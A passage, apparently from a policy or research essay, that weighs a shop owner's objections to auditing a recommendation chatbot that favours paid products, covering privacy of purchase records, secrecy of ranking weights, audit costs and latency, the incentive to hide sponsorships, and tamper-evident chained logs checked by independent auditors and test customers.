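A shop's owner could object that decision records contain personal data, and that a purchase history can reveal a pregnancy or an illness. The shop can limit the risk by storing references to purchases instead of copies, letting auditors work only on its own systems, and deleting the personal details after a few months. However, an auditor can't rerun a recommendation once the shop has deleted its inputs. Regular audits of recent conversations allow the shop to delete the data sooner. A shop that runs an open model on its own computers, as Wang and colleagues suggest for location data, also avoids sending purchase histories to another company.

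The owner may also want to keep the ranker's formula secret from competitors. The faithful sentence about headphones A reveals only that the payment changed the order, not the weights. A competitor who collected thousands of such sentences could estimate the weights, but the shop can limit requests per account. Auditors need the exact weights, but they can sign a confidentiality agreement. The shop should still disclose the payment to the customer, who needs to know about it to judge the recommendation.

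The cost is modest for an audit. Suppose each conversation has two stated reasons and the auditor also tests four unmentioned inputs. Changing each of the six separately gives seven versions, including the original. Running each version 100 times for 385 conversations takes 269,500 requests, which cost about $2,700 at one cent each. An inspectable ranker returns the same scores every time, so it needs only one recalculation per change. Explanations can also slow the chatbot down. Wang and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 takes about 1.25 seconds to write 50 words, while a large recommender usually has to respond within a few hundredths of a second. A shop can show the product at once and add the reason a moment later, or fill in a template from the record.

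The hardest objection, which the owner may not say aloud, is that the shop earns more if customers don't know about the payments. A plain "Sponsored" label may cost the shop little, since such labels had no clear effect on what people chose in the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues. But if the chatbot says "without that payment, I would have recommended B," the customer learns what to buy instead, and the shop would probably lose far more sales of A. Better technology doesn't remove this incentive. A shop could keep perfect records and still instruct its chatbot to say nothing about promotions.

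Somebody other than the shop has to choose the auditor and draw the sample. The shop's software can also add a short code to each record, calculated from the record before it. If the auditor keeps a copy of the latest code, the codes will no longer match when the shop changes or deletes an earlier record. The codes can't reveal a conversation the shop never recorded. To detect missing conversations, the auditor can chat with the shop as an ordinary customer, save the replies and check that those conversations appear in the log.
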